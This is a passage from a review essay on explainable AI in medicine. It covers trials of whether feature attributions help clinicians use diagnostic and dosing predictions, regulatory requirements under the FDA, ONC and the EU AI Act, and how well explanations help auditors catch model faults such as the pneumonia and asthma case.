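| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Judged by overall accuracy, the written explanation is the best display. But it did most harm when the AI was wrong, and it came out ahead only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of correct predictions, the two effects cancel when

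4.8*p* = 6.5(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.58. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate model, written explanations would lower their accuracy whenever the model was right less than 58% of the time. Alarms in hospitals are often right less than that. Only about a third of the alarms from the best single network in Taparugssanagorn and colleagues' sepsis study were correct.

The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each image, and without AI their first answer was correct 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant (95% interval −20.7 to 4.4 for the written explanation minus the prediction alone). MIT's account of the study, Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*,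 reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, which is true of the averages.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors. However, the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has also relied on bad advice, but this does not change the score. The 320 medical students who did the same task relied more on the AI, which supports the idea that expertise protects clinicians.

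The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were wrong on every image that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would still be wrong on two such images 78% of the time, and so could count as deferential. This may partly explain why deferential physicians had lower accuracy before they saw the AI's advice.

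Written explanations did help physicians in one way, by bringing their confidence more in line with their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.494 with these explanations and 0.084 without AI. A physician who knows when to be unsure can order another test or ask a colleague, though this experiment did not allow either.

The order also seemed to matter. In half of the design, participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and in the other half they saw the AI's first. Final accuracy was about the same, but with written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first. The researchers recommend asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

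### Experiments in which explanations helped

Explanations improved insulin dosing in a study by He, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with that dose and a ranked list of the factors behind it, such as earlier glucose values and insulin injections. Three specialists set the reference doses.

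| Assistance | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Average error fell significantly from the first row to the last, but neither step was significant alone. Confidence was already significantly higher with the AI dose alone. Accuracy improved mainly among the four junior clinicians, while confidence rose among both junior and senior clinicians. Every clinician saw the same cases in each round, and the conditions came in the same order for everyone. The rounds were at least a week apart, but familiarity with the patients could also have reduced the errors.

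He and colleagues then tested faulty explanations on ten cases. They shuffled the factors and their contributions, had experts check that the results made no medical sense, and left the AI's recommended dose unchanged. The explanations became less helpful and sometimes harmful, especially for junior doctors. So the content of the explanations seems to have influenced the clinicians, unlike the ranking in the experiment with 86 intensive care doctors.

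It is less clear whether this influence was desirable. The benefit score combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, and clinicians may be right to lose confidence in a system that gives nonsensical reasons. Also, the faults were in the explanations, not the doses, so the test doesn't show whether a good explanation helps a doctor notice a bad dose. After the researchers built rules from clinical guidelines into their explanation method, the overlap between its top ten factors and the specialists' choices rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. This makes the explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to the model.

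Two image studies found that adding explanations to an AI's output can improve clinicians' accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) gave physicians a language model's answers to radiology cases. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with step-by-step explanations than with the answer alone, and 9.7 points higher than with a list of possible diagnoses. The list did slightly worse than the answer alone, so the format of the explanation seems to matter.

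*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found almost no benefit from explanations in a similar comparison among 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy in reading brain scans was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with predictions and highlighted image regions. The gain from adding the highlighted regions was not significant.

The choice of comparison can make an explanation look more useful than it is. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received AI advice with either the contributions of the patient's features, similar examples, or only figures on the model's performance. Average sensitivity, the share of infected patients whom participants identified, was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three groups, compared with 0.10 when participants used a standard clinical rule.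 Participants therefore improved greatly on the rule even without an explanation of the individual prediction.

### The scoping review

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, published up to May 2025. Thirteen studies measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Of these, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

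Five out of 13 is not the rate at which explanations work, because a study counts as finding no effect if its result is not statistically significant, even if a useful effect remains possible. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is one of the six studies counted this way, although its interval for biased advice included a gain of 7 points. The studies also used different explanations, tasks and models, so they do not estimate one common effect.

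Two studies found that explanations led clinicians to accept correct advice more often, which improved their performance. In another two, explanations of wrong advice rightly lowered clinicians' trust. But in three studies, explanations made clinicians perform worse when the AI was wrong. Jackson and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for appropriate trust instead of more trust. They also recommend recording clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together, which only five of the 45 studies did.

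The review helps to explain why experience doesn't have a consistent effect either. Experts tended to trust AI less and follow it less often, so they rejected some wrong advice but also some correct advice. Whether this helped them overall depended on how their own accuracy compared with the AI's. Similarly, an explanation that only makes clinicians more likely to follow the model would improve the decisions of those who are less accurate than it and worsen the decisions of those who are more accurate.

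Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical practice, and only one followed clinicians' use of AI over time. None gave clinicians feedback on their performance, although such feedback is usually how people learn when to trust a tool.

### How much of the evidence concerns time-series diagnosis

The table sorts the main experiments by the two features needed to test appropriate reliance.

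| Experiment | Known wrong advice | Advice without explanation | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues (2023) | no | yes | sepsis doses |
| Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) | no | yes | sepsis doses |
| Festor and colleagues | yes | no | sepsis doses |
| Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) | yes | explanation not tested separately | sepsis treatment |
| He and colleagues | faulty explanations only | yes | insulin doses |
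| Jabbour and colleagues | yes | yes | diagnosis, with X-rays |
| Xu and colleagues | yes | yes | diagnosis from skin images |

Only the last two have both features, and they tested explanations of images. The favourable melanoma and radiology studies also used images. Of the 45 studies in the scoping review, 29 used images or video, 12 used written cases and four used electrocardiograms, which are time series but very different from hourly hospital records.

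The intensive care experiments are closer in setting, but they tested treatment advice. A doctor can compare a recommended dose with the usual range but has no such range for a 40% risk of septicaemia. Appropriate reliance is easier to measure for diagnoses than for doses, though, because a diagnosis can later turn out to be right or wrong. The insulin study comes closest to testing attributions for repeated measurements, but it had eight clinicians and did not concern diagnosis.

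None of these experiments both gave clinicians diagnoses predicted from hourly intensive care records, some of them wrong, and compared the prediction alone with the same prediction plus a ranking of variables. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether such rankings improve clinicians' reliance on predictions. Results from images suggest caution, but they may not apply here, because a clinician can check a lactate value against the chart in seconds, while a highlighted region of an X-ray still needs interpretation.

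Such an experiment would have to be large. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the confidence interval for the effect of explanations when the model's advice was biased implies a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so with 457 clinicians the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 7 points. Detecting half that effect with the same design would take four times as many clinicians, or about 1,800. Asking each clinician to judge more cases would reduce the number needed, as long as wrong predictions did not become so frequent that participants stopped trusting the model.

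## What regulators require and whether explanations help auditors find faults

American and European regulators ask mostly for information about a model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. None of their main rules requires a manufacturer to rank a model's input variables. In the United States, a good explanation can help a product avoid regulation as a medical device, but most intensive care alarms don't qualify for this exemption, however well the developer explains them.

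### The American test of independent review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
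3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require the manufacturer to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria but is not legally binding. For the fourth criterion, it recommends a plain-language description of the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the training data and the validation results. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected values in the patient's record.

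The closest thing in the guidance to a request for a variable ranking is its example of a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The program fails the fourth criterion partly because doctors cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". It also fails because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs and gives too little detail about its training and validation data.

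A ranking would address the first of these faults, but FDA doesn't specify how to calculate one or ask for evidence that it is faithful or stable. A developer could use LIME, which did worse than a random ranking in three of Fan and colleagues' nine comparisons, and following the guidance would not reveal the problem.

### Time-critical alarms and patterns

The 2022 version of this guidance, which FDA replaced in January 2026, listed risk scores, disease probabilities and time-critical outputs as failing the third criterion. A single risk score still fails it, but FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if a single output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

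The agency now considers urgency under the fourth criterion. It reasons that people rely too much on automated suggestions when they have no time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the criterion even if its explanation is accurate, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it.

The first criterion matters just as much for hourly records. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal or from a monitoring system. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, while the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. Routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally don't form a pattern, but the agency acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns. The table shows how it classifies some examples.

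| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Deterioration alert based on hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate | Device |
| Alarm for sepsis | Device |
| Prediction of death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Device |
| Estimate of the size of a heart attack from repeated troponin tests over 24 hours | Device |
| Estimate of the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | No enforcement of device rules |
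| Options for intravenous fluids based on daily blood results | Not a device if it meets the fourth criterion |

Most of the models in earlier sections resemble the examples in the first three rows. The benchmark's decompensation task predicts death within 24 hours from hourly vital signs, so a product based on it would almost certainly be a device. Predicting phenotypes is less urgent, but it uses the same hourly series, which would probably count as a pattern. A better explanation could not change this, because the software has to meet all four criteria. Zhu and colleagues' scorecards are harder to classify, since a day's highest heart rate is a single number that comes from repeated monitoring.

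At a March 2026 town hall on the new version, FDA officials said that software for intensive care patients is not automatically a device (transcript in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). A prediction of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours fails the fourth criterion, but some other predictions of harm in that period may meet it.

The officials also had no specific advice on what kind of usability test would show that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. This gap matters because clinicians can read an explanation and still follow a biased model, as they did in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. A test that only measures whether clinicians understood the explanation would miss this.

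### Disclosure rules for health record software

Another federal body, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these attributes cover the tool's developer and funding, intended use, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the information must be in plain language and accessible to users from the software.

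These "model cards" describe a tool in general and don't explain individual predictions. The California Attorney General (2026) compared them to nutrition labels in a letter to the agency. A hospital could learn from a card that a model was trained on records from a single Boston hospital, which a ranking of variables would not show.

ONC decided to abolish the model cards anyway, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). The original proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still eliminates the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule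 to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. Hospitals can still ask vendors for the same information after that, but certification will no longer guarantee that they get it.

### The European AI Act

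The European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. This category probably includes most software that predicts diagnoses or deterioration in intensive care.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The manufacturer must supply instructions covering the intended purpose, the accuracy, the foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, the performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe any technical features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable".

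Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of what may help, but does not require them. Abgrall and colleagues likewise conclude that the Act sets no specific level of explainability and requires documentation rather than explanation tools.

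Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation that made the decision has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers a separate list of uses, including emergency patient triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Most intensive care patients would therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a sepsis alarm. Even where the right applies, a list of attributions might not satisfy it, because attributions explain the model's output and not the doctor's decision.

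Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, and Articles 13 and 14 apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the date for medical devices to as late as 2 August 2028.

European data protection law requires organisations to inform people about automated decisions and the logic behind them. Abgrall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

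### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of a readable model exposing a fault. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate was a neural network. Another model, made up of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

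The pattern was real. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a generalised additive model, which has the form

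log-odds of death = b + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_ij f_ij(x_i, x_j).

Each f_j is a curve that shows how one variable changes the risk, and each f_ij is a map for a selected pair of variables. An auditor can plot every part of the model and read off its effect. In this model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did a history of heart disease. Developers can correct such a fault by redrawing or deleting the curve. In this case, the readable model was also about as accurate as a random forest.

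Accuracy tests would not have found the fault. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they receive immediate intensive care and 15% would die without it. A model trained on their records predicts a 5% risk. In a new sample of patients who receive the same care, 5% die, so the prediction looks accurate. But if a hospital uses the model to send these patients home, 15% die. Testing the model at another hospital would not reveal the fault if doctors there also send patients with asthma to intensive care.

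The asthma rule is a fault only for some uses. If a hospital wants to forecast how many patients will die under its usual care, 5% is the right prediction.

A ranking by absolute importance would have hidden the fault, because a doctor would expect asthma to matter in pneumonia. Signed attributions from a deep network could reveal it if they were faithful and the auditor looked at patients with asthma.

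### Faults the auditor isn't looking for

Attributions have exposed faults in deep networks too. DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. According to Abgrall and colleagues, heatmaps and artificially altered images showed that some networks relied on the patient's position or on the letter that marks the right side of the image. Such a marker is easy to recognise as irrelevant once a heatmap highlights it.

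Controlled experiments have been less encouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images, including hand X-rays, to rely on irrelevant signals such as a tag, a stripe or a blurred background. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation, including attributions, could help an auditor who did not know about the signal detect the network's dependence on it.

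The explanations were ineffective when the auditor did not already know the signal, especially for the blur, which has no obvious location in the image. A faulty network's explanations can look normal for images without the signal, so the auditor has to examine images that contain it. Attributions also raised false alarms, suggesting that sound networks depended on the signal.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues asked people to decide whether image classifiers were fit for sale. Participants failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on whether the predictions looked right.

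Problems also arise with tables of data, which are closer to hospital records. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools on a dataset with common faults, and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The participants built models for a living, so professional experience alone doesn't make someone a good auditor.

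An unknown signal may be even harder to find in intensive care records than in images. A heatmap can highlight a tag on an X-ray because the tag has its own location, but in a hospital table the irrelevant signal often shares a column with a relevant one. If a model has learned that a glucose of exactly 128 means that nobody tested the patient, the explanation attributes the prediction to glucose, which looks normal. To find the fault, an auditor would have to plot the model's output against glucose and notice a jump at 128.

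An auditor who suspects that a model relies on test orders can change the missingness masks and measure the effect on the predictions, without using attributions. Without a specific suspicion, the auditor has to notice something odd, and attributions performed worst in this situation in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue for relying on validation to show that a model is safe. A highlighted region of an X-ray shows which part of the image influenced the network's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. Doctors tend to assume it was the feature they would have used themselves. If an explanation looks wrong, they also can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. The researchers recommend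 thorough testing inside and outside the hospital that developed the model, and warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that validation alone cannot prevent a loss of human control over a technology that hospitals can adopt very quickly. They answer the X-ray argument by saying that glucose and body mass index, unlike a single pixel, have clear meanings on their own, so a clinician can judge whether it makes sense for the model to rely on them.

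That distinction is only partly convincing. A variable's name is clear, but the model may be using the timing of the test, a staff decision or a preset value instead of the patient's physiology. A clinician can misread "glucose" much as a doctor can misread a highlighted lung.

Cinà and colleagues argue more convincingly that an explanation can reveal an implausible model before a clinical trial begins, so that developers can discard it. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. The asthma case supports their argument, because tests on existing records would have missed the fault and a trial might have found it only after patients had died.

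The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help describe a model's behaviour in aggregate, but object to using them for individual decisions. Cinà and colleagues concede that explanation methods can be wrong, that users misinterpret them and that there is no objective standard for a good one. They also say that explanations cannot replace validation, and they recommend simple, readable models wherever possible. They think the field is not yet mature enough for guidelines to require particular methods, and suggest that developers should be free to choose a method but have to justify the choice.

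The main disagreement is about whether explanations help clinicians find faults at the bedside. Cinà and colleagues expect clinicians to use individual explanations to notice problems and report them, which could reveal faults that affect many patients. They support this mostly with argument rather than experiments. In the studies described in the previous section, clinicians did not reliably recognise a model's errors from its explanations, although none of those studies tested whether reports from many clinicians would together provide a useful warning.

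Critics of explanations ask why AI should be different from drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. Cinà and colleagues answer that hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because the ways the machines fail have to be controlled. This is a good reason to train users and document failures, but less clearly a reason to provide attributions for each patient.

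### What other evidence can detect

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, far below the 0.76 to 0.83 the developer had reported, and the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. A ranking of the model's variables would not have revealed either number.

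The table compares attributions with the other main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | Reliance on an obviously irrelevant variable | Poor accuracy, or an irrelevant signal inside a relevant variable |
| External validation | Loss of accuracy at another hospital | A fault that both hospitals' records share |
| Calibration | Risks that are too high or too low | Poor ordering of patients by risk |
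| Subgroup results | Poor performance in a known group | Groups that are very small or that nobody thought to examine |
| Uncertainty estimates | Predictions that vary between equally good models | Errors that all the models make |
| Monitoring | Changes in patients or hospital practice | Harm that occurs before the change becomes clear |

Attributions can fail to reveal poor calibration. Suppose a hospital has healthier patients than the one that supplied the training data, and each patient's true odds of death are half what the model predicts. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has predicted odds of 0.25, so the true odds are 0.125 and the true risk is 11%. Correcting the model subtracts the same constant from every patient's log-odds. SHAP values calculated in log-odds relative to the average prediction stay the same, and so does the AUROC. A hospital can find this fault only by comparing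 predictions with outcomes.

Subgroup results are informative only if the subgroup has enough patients. If 26 of 200 patients in a group die, the observed risk is 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 18%. A model that gave this group an average risk of 10% would predict 20 deaths, nearly a quarter fewer than observed, and still pass the test because 10% lies within the interval. The asthma fault would go undetected even with thousands of patients, because the prediction was correct for the care that patients with asthma received.

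Uncertainty estimates can flag individual patients whose predictions may be unreliable. The 200 networks that Dusenberry and colleagues trained sometimes gave widely different predictions for the same patient, and a hospital could display that spread next to the prediction. But Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) found in *Trust issues* that uncertainty estimates do not reliably identify patients who differ from those in the training data, for whom a warning would be most useful.

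Validation can itself be misleading. Abgrall and colleagues cite the Hypotension Prediction Index, which forecasts low blood pressure during surgery, as a model that is useful without a simple physiological explanation. But Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias*, point out that the validation data counted patients as free of hypotension only while their mean pressure was above 75 mmHg. A pressure of 70 was therefore always a sign of hypotension in those data, although in practice many patients stay at 70 without getting worse. Enevoldsen and Vistisen found this problem by examining how the developers had selected the data, not by explaining the model's predictions.

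Of the evidence in the table, only monitoring after deployment reflects how staff respond to the model, and those responses make the results hard to interpret. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of death for each of 100 patients, and its alarms prompt treatment that halves the risk. Only 20 die, so the model appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two, although it helped save 20 lives. If the hospital retrains it on these records, the new model may rate such patients as low risk, the same fault as in the asthma case. To avoid this, the hospital has to record which patients triggered an alarm and what treatment followed, and ideally compare them with similar patients whose alarms staff did not see.
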